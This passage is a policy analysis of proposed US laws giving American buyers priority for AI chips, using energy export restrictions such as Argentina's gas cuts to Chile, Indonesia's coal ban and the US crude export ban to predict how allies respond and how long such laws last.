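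The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, would give BIS clear authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled chips, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. It still needs to pass the Senate, where two Republicans and two Democrats back a companion bill, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The act matters most for data centres in the United States, because the November rule sets conditions on chips that someone exports or transfers and leaves much of the 2009 opinion in place. A cloud company that buys chips in the United States and rents them from Virginia to a Chinese customer therefore seems to fall outside the rule.

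The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, is much weaker. Existing law stops cloud companies from giving customer records to the government, and the bill would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of its sponsors, John Moolenaar, said it would require companies to verify users' identities, but *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes only voluntary reports. Identity checks are harder and more useful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a path of least resistance for restricted buyers, and expects the Remote Access Security Act to bring in checks like the ones banks run on new customers.

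Almost none of this would help an American start-up waiting for chips. Under the November rule, if a Malaysian company can't get a licence, Microsoft can still install the same chips in Malaysia and rent them to customers in Jakarta. On 20 November Trump went further and told reporters, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries," though he gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials. Such a ban would keep the chips in the United States, but the customers in Jakarta could still rent them.

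## How do allies and customers respond, and what would that do to the spread of AI?

Customers who lose a supplier usually protest first, then pay more for whatever they can get quickly. If the cutoff lasts, they build a way to do without the supplier, and some take years to come back. Chile did all of this when it lost Argentine gas. Indonesia's coal customers only protested and paid higher prices, and Japan objected to Australia's gas rules before losing any gas. No ally has yet lost access to American AI chips, so a forecast for compute has to start from these energy cases.

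### Chile replaces its only gas supplier

Chile began importing gas from Argentina in 1996, soon after the two governments signed an agreement on gas trade. Companies then spent $4.9 billion on pipelines and gas-fired power stations, according to the International Energy Agency's review of Chilean energy policy (IEA, 2009). By 2004 gas produced a third of Chile's electricity. Argentina was the only foreign supplier, and it charged about $2.50 per million British thermal units.

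Argentina began holding back gas on 1 April 2004, after its price freeze led to shortages at home. The first cut reduced Chile's daily supply by 14 per cent. Within a week Chile had complained in a formal letter that the cut breached the agreement, and President Ricardo Lagos said it had damaged trust between the two countries, according to MercoPress (2004).

The complaint didn't restore full gas shipments. Argentina withheld 59 per cent of its shipments on one day in August 2005 and 64 per cent on 17 May 2007, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. At times in 2007 and 2008 it sent only enough for homes and businesses in Santiago, and the two presidents had to negotiate to get even that much. Chilean power companies took Argentine producers to court, and the producers argued that events beyond their control excused them.

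Chile's quick substitute for gas was diesel. Gas-fired power stations that switched lost about a fifth of their efficiency, and the wholesale price of electricity rose from $40 a megawatt-hour in 2004 to $120 in 2008 and 2009. Expensive oil and a drought, which cut hydroelectric output, caused part of that rise. Chile avoided blackouts partly by using less electricity. The government handed out efficient light bulbs and extended summer time, power companies paid customers to cut back, and electricity use on the main grid was 8 per cent below forecast.

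A lasting replacement took much longer. In May 2004, a month after the first cut, Lagos asked the state oil company to lead a project to import LNG, according to Offshore Technology. MercoPress' *Next July Chile begins to cut its Argentine natural gas dependency* (2009) reported that the first cargo was due at the new Quintero terminal in July 2009, more than five years later. Quintero cost about $1.2 billion and could at first supply 2 billion cubic metres a year. A second terminal, due in 2010, would bring the total to 4 billion, half the volume Chile had contracted from Argentina.

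Chilean companies also moved away from gas. In April 2009, coal plants made up 56 per cent of the generating capacity under construction and LNG-fired plants 6 per cent.

Argentina lost Chile's gas business for more than a decade. Its pipelines to Chile stood mostly empty, and about eleven years after the first cut it was planning to buy gas from Chile's LNG terminals through the same pipelines, according to Argus. The planned purchases were a quarter of the daily volume Argentina had once contracted to send. Exports to Chile resumed only in 2018, after shale drilling had raised Argentine output. Chile's return shows that a supplier with cheap gas can win customers back. But Argentina's output fell for years after 2006, so it would have had little gas to sell Chile in the meantime anyway.

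### Indonesia's coal ban

On 31 December 2021 Indonesia, the world's largest exporter of thermal coal, banned all coal exports for January because its policy of reserving coal for the home market had failed. Miners had to sell 25 per cent of their output at home, where power stations paid at most $70 a tonne, according to VnExpress's *Indonesia relaxes export ban to allow 37 coal vessels to depart*. Mid-grade Australian coal averaged about $100 a tonne that December, so miners gave up about $30 on every tonne they sold to an Indonesian power station. Many missed their quotas. The state power company ran so short that officials expected almost 20 power stations to shut down, according to the mining magazine E&MJ.

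Indonesia exported about 400 million tonnes of coal in 2020, and China, India, Japan and South Korea took 73 per cent of its exports the following year, according to The Diplomat (2022). The Jakarta Post's *Japan urges Indonesia to end coal export ban* (2022) reported that Japan asked Indonesia to lift the ban less than a week after it began. South Korea and the Philippines soon did the same. Buyers also turned to other exporters and bid up their prices. Between 31 December 2021 and 19 January 2022, the price of Australian coal rose by 31 per cent and that of similar South African coal by 56 per cent, according to figures in S&P Global (2022).

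The government began easing the ban in the second week of January, when it released 37 of the roughly 120 ships loading or waiting to load. About a week later it let 139 mining companies export again because they had met their domestic quotas, according to Argus' *Indonesia eases coal export ban*.

The protests probably mattered less than the extra 7.5 million tonnes of coal that the state power company had secured by the time the ships left. Miners had also been lobbying, and the government let the companies that had obeyed the reservation rule resume exports first, which suggests that it was using the ban to enforce that rule.

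After Indonesia banned coal exports for a few weeks, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons expected buyers to keep worrying about another ban. Any such worry didn't show in the trade figures, since Indonesia's coal exports passed 500 million tonnes in 2023. The war in Ukraine had made buyers keen for any coal they could get, and a few weeks is too short a time to build an alternative.

### Japan objects before losing any gas

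Japan's complaints about Australia concern gas that it might not get in future. In 2023, after Australia capped its domestic gas price, Takayuki Ueda, who runs Inpex, the largest Japanese investor in Australia, publicly criticised the country's energy policy. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie saw the bluntness of his speech as a sign of alarm at the highest levels in Tokyo.

The complaints returned when Australia announced a national gas reservation in May 2026. Japan, which bought 32 per cent of Australia's LNG exports in 2024, and South Korea, which bought 15 per cent, warned that the scheme would discourage new projects and reduce output (Pearlman, 2026, *Australian plan to partly reserve gas for residents causes jitters in Asia*). Australian officials travelled to both countries to explain it. The government had already said that the scheme would exempt existing contracts, so the protests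 did not cause that exemption.

The government softened the scheme in September, but gas companies in Australia had opposed it at least as strongly as Japan had, and The Nightly attributes the change to them. Ministers refused another request, to let exporters offer gas in Australia without having to sell it there, according to the Australian Government's *Press conference at Parliament House* (2026).

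The amounts at stake look small. The scheme would reserve at most 200 petajoules a year, or about 3.7 million tonnes of LNG. Australia exported 38.7 million tonnes in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Australian gov't softens, delays proposal for domestic gas reserve* (2026), so the scheme would take less than 5 per cent of annual exports at that rate. Kevin Morrison of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA) told Pearlman that the worry was "overbaked", since Australians are using less gas each year.

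IEEFA also points out that Japanese companies resell LNG across South and South-East Asia, so Japan's lobbying is partly about trade. Still, the worry has some basis, because many long-term Australian contracts expire between 2027 and 2029 and the new rule will apply to their replacements.

Asian gas buyers had leverage over Australia because it imports much of its petrol and diesel from the region. Without any of them having to cut off a shipment, the government ruled out a tax on gas exports in spring 2026 for fear of damaging relations with the countries that send it fuel, according to Gas Processing News' *Australia requires LNG exporters reserve 20% of gas for east coast market* (2026).

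### Fuel restrictions during the Iran war

The 2026 war in the Gulf produced many export restrictions at once. In the Brookings policy brief *Export restrictions don't solve scarcity; they redistribute it*, Heerman and Wessel (2026) count 26 on energy and farm goods by 13 countries, 21 of them on energy. Angeles and Sancho had counted 48 new export barriers by mid-June, so the total depends a good deal on what researchers count as a separate measure.

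Some fuel export restrictions set off others. Russia banned diesel exports on 8 July after Ukrainian drones hit its refineries. Six days later Kyrgyzstan, which gets most of its fuel from Russia, banned exports too. Kazakhstan planned to extend its ban into 2027 for a similar reason, according to OPIS's *Countries Impose Fuel Export Restrictions During Global Energy Crisis*. Thailand stopped most exports but continued limited shipments to Laos, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore and Vietnam. A government can therefore put home buyers first and still favor some foreign customers over others.

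On 13 April the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the IEA asked governments not to hoard fuel. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said that export controls "only make the imbalance worse", according to The Maritime Executive's *IMF Warns Against Fuel Hoarding* (2026). The appeal had little visible effect. Russia restricted jet fuel in June and diesel in July. China eased its fuel ban that summer, but its own drivers were then using over 10 per cent less petrol and diesel than a year earlier.

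Importers couldn't replace the lost supply quickly. Japan had bought 91 per cent of its crude from countries that ship through the Strait of Hormuz, and its total crude imports in April were 64 per cent lower than a year before. The International Trade Centre, an agency of the UN and the World Trade Organization, was tracking 12 goods. Other exporters raised their shipments of 10 of them but fully made up the loss for only two, according to UN News' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026).

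Poorer countries fared worst. *How 60 nations have responded to the global energy crisis* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that Ethiopia, Kenya and Zambia had severe fuel shortages by early April, even though they buy less through the strait than Asian countries do. The strait's closure caused most of the shortages, and nobody has separated out the share due to export restrictions. For an earlier crisis, Heerman and Wessel cite research that attributes about 45 per cent of the rise in world rice prices between 2006 and 2008, and nearly 30 per cent of the rise in wheat prices, to export restrictions and similar policies.

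Some importers have since started spending on security of supply. Japan's parliament passed a law on 2 December to subsidise companies that bring in crude by routes avoiding Hormuz, according to IANS's *Japan's parliament passes law to help firms diversify oil procurement routes* (2026). New Zealand and Singapore tried a cheaper method. WTO rules let members restrict exports to relieve a critical shortage, and the two governments have promised not to use that exception against each other for a list of essential goods. There has been no shortage to test the promise. Heerman and Wessel suggest that larger groups of friendly countries could copy it, but doubt that such promises would hold without a penalty for breaking them.

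China banned helium exports after the strait closed again in July 2026. Chip factories use helium for cooling, and the war had stopped gas exports from Qatar, one of the biggest helium producers. China imports most of the helium it uses, so the ban probably took little off the world market, but it shows how quickly a fuel crisis can spread to an input that AI chips need.

### Who has AI compute, and whose chips are they?

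American companies own most of the world's AI compute. By King's estimates, American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, though some of those chips are in other countries. Epoch AI surveyed the large AI supercomputers it could identify in early 2025 and found about 75 per cent of their processing power in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, but the gap is so wide that the chips it missed are unlikely to close it.

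Other countries have very little AI compute. In 2025 researchers at Oxford University found AI-specialised data centres in only 32 countries, and American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of those that outside customers could use. Most governments therefore depend on the United States for both the chips and the companies that rent them out.

Many have launched national compute programmes to reduce that dependence:

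- South Korea agreed with Nvidia in October 2025 on more than 260,000 chips, with up to 50,000 for the government and the rest for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai.
- India's government had by late 2025 gathered about 38,000 chips that start-ups and researchers can rent for less than a dollar an hour.
- The European Union has chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", most of them attached to public supercomputers, and announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.
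- Britain plans to expand its public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) links the growth of these programmes to Washington's unpredictability. It argues that countries should be careful about relying on AI systems they don't control, and names the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan as partners whose planning suffers each time the US changes its rules.

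The programmes mostly shift the dependence to chip suppliers. A European gigafactory would give European governments control over who uses the chips, but it would still buy them from Nvidia or AMD under US export rules. The programmes are also small. If the EU built all five gigafactories with chips like Nvidia's B200, their combined computing power would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 7 to 8 per cent of what American cloud companies already owned by the end of 2025.

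The Gulf states negotiated directly with Washington. Under a preliminary deal in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year while paying for data centres in the United States. That November the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, a small start towards the volumes discussed in May.

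Few countries other than China have bought Chinese AI chips in quantity. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Huawei processors, and within days her office withdrew the statement. The US government had just warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might break American export rules. Huawei also has few chips to spare while Chinese companies are short of compute.

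### What each type of law would do abroad

Official US policy since July 2025 has been to export more AI. An executive order that month directed the Commerce Department to support "full-stack" packages, in which American companies sell a foreign government chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications together. The aim was to get other countries to build on American technology before they could build on China's.

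A home-priority law that applies only to countries of concern fits that policy, because friendly buyers lose nothing. A law that gives American buyers priority over every foreign buyer contradicts it, because American salespeople would be offering chips to governments that the law ranks behind American buyers. In the earlier hypothetical example, chipmakers produce 100 chips a quarter, American buyers want 90, friendly countries 35 and countries of concern 5. The table shows what friendly countries would get.

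| Type of law | Chips for friendly countries, out of 35 ordered | What buyers there would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| No home priority | 27 | Wait in the same queue as Americans |
| Priority over countries of concern only | 27 or 28 | Carry on as before |
| Priority over every foreign buyer | 9 | Rent from American companies and look for other suppliers |
| Ban on placing advanced chips abroad | 0 | Rent everything beyond the chips they already own |

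If American buyers had priority over everyone, friendly countries would lose two thirds of their new chips, or 18 of every 27. Their use of AI would fall by less, because they could rent chips abroad. Suppose a third of the lost chips would have done work that can't leave the country, such as processing hospital records or government files. If buyers rented replacements for the other 12, they would have the equivalent of 21 chips, a fall of 22 per cent. That is close to the best case, because foreign renters would have to outbid the customers for whom American cloud companies ordered their chips.

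For many uses, distance hardly matters. The round trip between London and a data centre in Virginia adds about a tenth of a second, while a long answer takes many seconds to produce. An office worker in Milan who uses an American chatbot wouldn't notice where the chips were. AI would spread more slowly among companies and governments that want to train their own models, keep data at home, or run AI in factories and weapons that can't rely on a foreign connection.

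Poorer countries would lose in a different way from the fuel importers of 2026. Kenya needs tankers to deliver diesel, but Kenyans can use a model that runs in Oregon. Most poor countries buy hardly any AI chips, so a rule about who gets chips first would do them little direct harm, but higher prices for renting compute would hurt them. AI companies short of compute would also be likely to ration free services before paid ones, and people in poor countries are the least able to pay. If Nvidia had only 9 chips left for all its customers in friendly countries, it would probably send them to the Gulf or Japan, where the orders are largest, so a university in Nairobi could wait a very long time for its order.

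Giving domestic buyers priority only over buyers in countries of concern would barely slow the spread of AI elsewhere. The November 2026 licence rules and the Chip Security Act would hurt foreign operators more, but mostly by shifting business to American firms, whose customers in Brazil or Malaysia could still use AI.

Customers also respond to what they think a government might do next. Nothing in the House version of the GAIN AI Act would affect Japan, but Japanese planners have watched one administration cap chip imports for most of the world, and the next abandon that rule, draft worldwide licences, withdraw them and then talk of keeping data centres from going abroad. Several policy changes in two years are harder to dismiss as an accident than Indonesia's three-week ban was. National compute programmes are partly insurance against further changes.

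### How quickly could other suppliers appear?

A country cut off from American chips could rent compute within weeks at a higher price, much as Chile burned diesel when Argentina cut its gas exports. The country would still depend on the United States, since most of the companies with compute to rent out are American.

A customer country could also use less compute. Chile held its electricity use 8 per cent below forecast, partly with energy-saving light bulbs and a publicity campaign, and AI developers have much more room to save than that. They can use smaller models, or redesign the software so that each answer takes less computing. Chatham House cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released a strong model cheaply despite limited access to advanced chips.

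Replacing Nvidia's chips would take years, and American law would still cover many of the obvious alternatives. AMD and Google are American, so a home-priority law would apply to them too. South Korean start-ups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI design AI processors, but Samsung or TSMC makes them with American technology, so the US government could control where they go. A new design usually takes two or three years, and customers then have to rewrite programs built for Nvidia's software. Japan is subsidising a new manufacturer, Rapidus, which aims to start mass production of very advanced chips in 2027. It has yet to show that it can make them in volume at a price customers will pay.

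Chile took five years to build a terminal to import a fuel that several countries already sold. AI chips have fewer sellers and are harder to make, so a full replacement outside both American and Chinese control is probably more than five years away. A Chinese alternative could come sooner if Huawei had chips left over after supplying its home market. A law that put American buyers ahead of every foreign buyer would help Huawei find customers, because a ministry that can't get an Nvidia chip for a year has less reason to care that Huawei's is slower.

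The Argentine case suggests that some customers would return once American chips were plentiful again. Others would by then have trained their engineers and written their software for a different system, so switching back to Nvidia would cost them much more than it would cost a Chilean power station to reopen the valve on Argentine gas.

### What chip suppliers could withhold

American chip designers depend on TSMC in Taiwan, memory makers in South Korea, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. They also depend on Japanese companies for most of the light-sensitive chemicals those machines need. A broad home-priority law would put customers in all four places behind American ones.

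China has already shown that a supplier of inputs can retaliate. On 4 April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets made from them, which car makers and weapons manufacturers need. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* presents this as a response to US chip controls, but it came two days after Trump announced steep tariffs, which look like the more immediate cause. The link to export controls was clearer that autumn. In late September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and on 9 October China widened its rare-earth controls. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures.

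Allies have used chip materials against each other too. In July 2019, during a dispute over forced labour in the Second World War, Japan tightened export licensing for three materials that Samsung and SK Hynix needed. Japan cited security, but most South Koreans saw the move as punishment. The factories kept running while Samsung and its suppliers found other sources and made more at home. Japan lifted the curbs in March 2023, after permanently losing some of its sales.

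An ally would think hard before restricting its own exports to the United States. If South Korea withheld memory chips, SK Hynix would lose its best customer, and South Korea and Taiwan both rely on American military protection. When Trump threatened to stop diesel exports in autumn 2026, European governments gave way and put more of their own fuel on the market. That suggests many allies would negotiate before retaliating.

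South Korea would have the milder option of copying the American law. If US buyers had first claim on Nvidia's chips, the South Korean government could give Korean chip designers first claim on Korean memory, just as Kyrgyzstan banned fuel exports after Russia did. Nvidia would then receive less memory and could build fewer chips for everyone, including Americans.

Allied governments could also stop helping with the controls on China, and they would lose very little by doing so. The United States depends on the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of Chinese factories, and under the MATCH Act it would ask them for tighter controls. A Dutch minister whose own researchers had just lost their place in the queue for Nvidia chips would find it hard to defend a rule that reduces ASML's sales to China, which made up about a third of its machine sales in 2025.

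If a law ranked only countries of concern behind American buyers, allies would lose no chips and so would have no loss to respond to. ASML and Tokyo Electron would still object to the MATCH Act, but they would do so even without a home-priority law.

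## When and why are export restrictions repealed?

An ally deciding whether to build its own supply of chips has to guess how long an American restriction would last. Energy restrictions have lasted from three weeks to 40 years, and the harm they did explains little of the difference. American crude sold at its steepest discount in 2011, when almost nobody was campaigning against the export ban, but Congress didn't repeal the ban until 2015, when the discount had nearly disappeared.

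| Restriction | How long it lasted | What ended it or keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian coal ban | A few weeks in January 2022 | Power stations had secured enough coal |
| Canada's National Energy Program | 1980 to 1985 | A new government, after world prices had fallen |
| Alaskan crude ban | 1973 to 1995 | A glut on the West Coast and a deal with shipping unions |
| US crude ban | 1975 to 2015 | The shale surplus, a producers' campaign and a deal over renewable energy |
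| Russian fuel bans | On and off since September 2023 | The government extends or lifts them every few months |
| Western Australian gas reservation | Since 2006 | Mild terms, and large gas users who defend it |

### The American crude ban, from 1975 to repeal

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 required the president to prohibit exports of crude oil and natural gas, except those he judged to be in the national interest. The Commerce Department wrote the rule for crude but never the one for gas, as Slocum (2015) noted in *Consumer & Small Business Benefits From Preserving Oil Export Ban*, his testimony to a House committee on behalf of the consumer group Public Citizen. Gas exporters already needed a federal licence, which may be why nobody pushed for the gas rule.

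For three decades the US ban on crude exports cost almost nobody anything. American output fell for most of that time, and by 2005 the country was importing about 10 million barrels of crude a day. Oil companies had no reason to lobby for the right to export oil that they could sell to a nearby refinery at the same price. The Reagan administration had also lifted restrictions on exports of refined fuel in 1981 and of crude to Canada in 1985, which satisfied two groups that might otherwise have complained.

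Shale drilling then raised American output from about 5 million barrels a day in 2006 to 9.1 million at the end of 2014. Refiners at first made room for the new light oil by importing less light crude. Shipments from Nigeria, a big supplier, fell from 1.1 million barrels a day in July 2010 to 98,000 in March 2015. Refiners were running out of light imports to cut, so producers expected larger discounts.

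Slocum dates the campaign for repeal to 2013. That June the American Petroleum Institute, the main oil lobby, wrote a memo about using World Trade Organization rules against the export limits, and Bloomberg News reported it in November. In 2014 about a dozen producers, including ConocoPhillips, formed a group to lobby for exports. Four refining companies responded by forming Consumers and Refiners United for Domestic Energy, or CRUDE.

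The refiners stood to lose their cheap oil. The United Steelworkers, which represents many refinery workers, sided with them. Public Citizen expected repeal to raise gasoline prices, and environmental groups expected it to increase drilling.

Each side relied on research that interested companies had paid for or promoted. Slocum listed the funders of studies that predicted cheaper gasoline after repeal. The American Petroleum Institute had paid for ICF's study, and companies including ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Halliburton had paid for IHS's. But Slocum himself relied on a survey that CRUDE had released when he argued that American refineries could absorb 3.2 million barrels a day of very light oil by 2016, more than the forecast supply of 2.5 million.

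Slocum's best evidence that drivers were gaining from the ban came from Barclays. The bank's analysts found that American gasoline cost $4.73 a barrel more than north-west European gasoline between 2008 and 2010, but only $1.20 more in 2014. They credited the ban with the $3.53 fall in the gap, about 8 cents a gallon. But they also found that American diesel became $1.11 a barrel more expensive relative to European diesel between 2008–10 and 2011–14, which they attributed to strong industrial demand. If demand can change the gap for diesel, it can also change the gap for gasoline, so the 8 cents is weak evidence that the ban helped drivers.

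In October 2015 the House voted 261 to 159 to repeal the crude oil export ban, short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a threatened White House veto. Republican leaders then put repeal into the year-end spending bill and bargained with Democrats, who got five more years of tax credits for wind and solar power and three more years of a federal fund that buys land for conservation. Congress also compensated some of those who stood to lose from repeal. Independent refiners got a tax break on the cost of transporting oil, and owners of American-flagged ships that serve as a military reserve got larger subsidies.

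The timing made this bargain easier, and the bill passed even though the argument over gasoline prices was still unsettled. Gasoline cost about $2 a gallon in December 2015, so few voters were worried about its price. Oil producers had lost more than half their revenue per barrel since mid-2014 and wanted any gain they could get.

Congress had ended the Alaskan ban in much the same way 20 years earlier. Alaskan crude had piled up on the West Coast and lowered prices for Californian producers, but seafarers' unions defended the ban because American crews carried the oil between American ports. The unions stopped defending it when the 1995 law required exporters to use American-flagged ships.

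Under the 2015 law, the president can limit crude exports for up to a year, and renew the limit, after declaring a national emergency. To limit exports without an emergency, officials must find that exports have caused lasting shortages or prices well above world levels, and that jobs are at risk. Free exports normally raise the home price to the world level but no higher, so the price test is very hard to pass.

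### Canada's National Energy Program

Canada's federal government had held the price of Canadian oil below the world price since 1973, and had taxed exports by roughly the difference. In October 1980, after world prices had jumped again, Pierre Trudeau's Liberal government extended this policy with the National Energy Program. The program added taxes on production, offered grants that favoured Canadian-owned companies, and aimed for Canadians to own half of the industry by 1990.

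Most of the oil was in Alberta, and most of its users lived in Ontario and Quebec. The Liberals held no seats in Alberta, so they could impose the cost on the province without losing seats there. Alberta's premier, Peter Lougheed, cut the province's oil output in stages during 1981 until the federal government agreed to higher prices that September.

World oil prices fell from about $35 a barrel in 1981 to under $30 by 1985, though the program's planners had expected them to keep rising. The fall reduced the tax revenue and the discount for consumers in the east. Brian Mulroney's Progressive Conservatives won the 1984 election by a landslide after promising to end the program. In March 1985, his government agreed with the oil-producing provinces to deregulate oil prices and drop the export tax from June.

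A free-trade agreement with the United States that took effect in 1989 then made the policy hard to bring back. Under it, Canada could not use export limits to cut the share of its oil supply going to American buyers below its recent level. NAFTA later kept this clause, which lasted until 2020.

Unlike the United States, Canada had no new surplus of oil, but in both countries the policy ended when it was saving domestic buyers little money. Toronto voters had much less to lose from ending it in 1984 than in 1980, while Albertans were as angry about it as ever.

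### Russia's renewable bans

Russia's government has only ever banned fuel exports temporarily, so it has never repealed the bans for good. It banned petrol and diesel exports in September 2023, shortly after halving the subsidy that compensates refiners for selling at home. The cut had given refiners more reason to export, and domestic prices had risen sharply. Within weeks the government restored the subsidy and let refiners export diesel by pipeline if they sold at least half of their output at home.

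Russia lifted its petrol ban in November 2023, brought it back in March 2024, suspended it in May and restored it in August. Ukrainian drone attacks on refineries then became a regular reason for new limits. The current diesel ban runs until 31 January 2027.

An end date therefore doesn't mean that a policy will end. In Russia, officials have reviewed fuel supplies every few months, then lifted the ban if refineries had recovered or extended it if they hadn't. The subsidy also weakens opposition to the ban by repaying refiners for part of their losses. Traders who buy fuel to resell abroad get no subsidy, but they have little influence.

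### Restrictions that last

Western Australia's reservation has survived for 20 years partly because companies know its terms before they build and those terms cost exporters little. Industrial buyers, including Alcoa, which uses large amounts of gas to refine alumina, have also lobbied for it through a group called the DomGas Alliance.

U.S. restrictions on log exports are a case outside energy where the government bears much of the loss. Congress has restricted exports of unprocessed logs from federal forests in the West since 1973, and made the limits permanent in 1990. Sawmills defend the rule because it keeps their logs cheap. Private forest owners can export freely, and they gain when federal logs stay out of foreign markets, so the companies that might have campaigned for repeal have a reason to oppose it.

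### The 2026 test

Voters in 2026 had more reason to want export limits than at any time since the 1970s. American crude rose from $67 a barrel before the Iran war to more than $101 on 19 March. That day Vice President JD Vance, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told the American Petroleum Institute's board that they had ruled out an export ban, as Cai and Lefebvre (2026) reported in *Trump officials rule out oil export ban in meeting with industry execs*.

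Two House Democrats proposed bans with different end points. Ro Khanna's *Gasoline Export Ban Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would ban gasoline exports once the average American price had been at least $3.12 a gallon for seven days, and lift the ban once the price had been below that for seven days. The president could exempt exports in the national interest. Brad Sherman's *Stop Oil Exports to Lower Gas Prices Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would ban exports of crude, gasoline and diesel during military operations against Iran. Sherman had earlier urged Trump to use his powers under the 2015 law to halt crude exports, according to Rigzone's *Bill Seeks Moratorium on US Oil Exports*. Neither bill has become law.

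Khanna's price trigger is clear, but it could keep a ban in place for a long time. The pre-war price of gasoline was only 18 cents below the $3.12 trigger, which the bill doesn't adjust for inflation. Khanna had proposed a similar ban under President Biden, to last as long as prices were above their 2019 average, according to Vote Smart's *Khanna Introduces Legislation to Bring Down Gas Prices for Americans*. That average was about $2.60 a gallon, and gasoline has cost more than that since 2021, so the ban, which Khanna called temporary, would still be in force today.

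The administration kept refusing to restrict exports. In May Burgum called export curbs "kind of bad on all accounts" (Bloomberg Law, *Burgum Dismisses US Oil Export Curbs as 'Bad on All Accounts'*, 2026). By August Trump was attacking oil companies over their profits, and executives and some White House officials were working together to prevent any limits on exports (Lefebvre and Bikales, *'All hands on deck'*, 2026). The industry had plenty of access to the administration. By one estimate it spent $450 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections (Kurt Cobb, *As U.S. oil and refined product exports soar*, commentary in Resilience, 2026).

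The refusals nearly ended in September, when diesel reached a record of about $6.50 a gallon six weeks before the midterm elections. Republicans split over an export ban depending on what their states do with the fuel. Roll Call's *Trump says administration is weighing diesel export restrictions* (2026) reports that Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa, where farms depend on diesel, called for a temporary embargo, as did Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska, who was in a close race. Lawmakers from the Gulf Coast, where refiners export much of their fuel, opposed one. Trump backed a ban and could have ordered one under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict trade in an emergency.

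Oil companies would have lost their highest-priced sales, but opposition went well beyond them. The US Chamber of Commerce and dozens of other trade groups urged Trump to reject any export limit, according to International Business Times' *Trump Faces Pushback Over Diesel Export Ban* (2026). Analysts told Roll Call that prices might fall for a while on the Gulf Coast and in the upper Midwest, but rise in the Northeast and on the West Coast, which rely more on imported fuel. Bob McNally, the former Bush adviser, warned that the country would lose its reputation as a safe place to invest "for a generation". The Center on Global Energy Policy added that other governments might copy the ban.

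On 2 October the G7 agreed to release 100 million barrels of oil and fuel and not to limit energy exports to each other, according to Fortune's *After threatening to ban U.S. exports of diesel fuel, Trump admits* (2026). Trump then dropped the idea of a ban, and his administration had imposed no limit by early December. One energy researcher estimated that extra European diesel could reduce demand for American exports and lower US prices by 25 to 50 cents a gallon. If so, threatening a ban got Trump part of what imposing one might have achieved. The G7 promise doesn't cover Latin American countries, which buy much of the fuel that the United States exports, so a future president could cut them off without breaking it.

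American companies exported about 11 million barrels a day of crude and other petroleum products in 2025, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. Few companies lost sales when Congress banned crude exports in 1975, but a ban on all of these products would have hurt some of the richest companies in the country. Their influence probably helped to prevent such a ban, though it's hard to say how much, because most economists were also telling the White House that a ban would fail.

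### A claim that later events could test

These cases suggest that governments repeal a costly export restriction when home buyers no longer gain much from it, usually because supply is plentiful or world prices have fallen, and the sellers who lose from it have organised. Better evidence that the restriction does harm seems to matter much less. Economists had found by 2012 that cheap Midwestern crude did not lower fuel prices for drivers, but the US ban on crude exports lasted three more years.

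The claim would be wrong if governments often repealed restrictions during shortages, or kept costly ones through long surpluses despite organised opposition. Western Australia is close to a counterexample. Gas there was plentiful and cheap in 2020, and the state's exporters are large and well organised, yet the reservation survived, probably because its terms are mild. This is why the claim covers only costly restrictions. The pattern also comes from only six cases, so it needs testing on new ones.

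Restrictions with end dates are lifted and reimposed as supply changes, as in Russia, because someone has to decide each time whether to continue them. Restrictions with a trigger also follow supply, but only if the trigger is adjusted as the market changes. If the trigger is a fixed dollar price, inflation makes it outdated and the temporary measure becomes permanent.

### How long a home-priority compute law might last

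Congress banned crude exports in 1975, when American oil producers had little to export and so little reason to fight the ban. Nvidia already had billions of dollars of sales in China when senators proposed the GAIN AI Act, and it lobbied to keep the act out of the defence bill. A new home-priority law is much harder to pass than the 1975 ban was, because the companies that would lose sales are already organised to oppose it.

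The companies likely to benefit from the act gave it less support. Microsoft publicly backed it in November 2025, and Amazon reportedly told Senate staff in private that it did too. Refiners in 2015 were defending profits they already earned, whereas the cloud companies were asking for a new benefit that would hurt their most important supplier.

Cloud companies would have more reason to defend a law once it was in force, because those that had planned their data centres around early deliveries would lose money if Congress repealed it. They could then lobby against repeal, as CRUDE did. But cloud companies also install American chips in Ireland, Japan and many other countries, and a law that put every American site first could delay those projects. They are therefore likely to defend priority over Chinese buyers but seek exemptions from any broader rule. The House version of the GAIN AI Act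 already included an exemption for "trusted" American operators.

Chip rules also go out of date much faster than oil rules. A barrel of crude was much the same in 2015 as in 1975, but Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two. The H100 of 2022 scored more than three times the performance cut-off in the Senate's first GAIN AI text, and the B200 of 2024 scored more than seven times the cut-off. A fixed threshold therefore covers more of a company's products each year, just as inflation makes a fixed gasoline price threshold easier to exceed.

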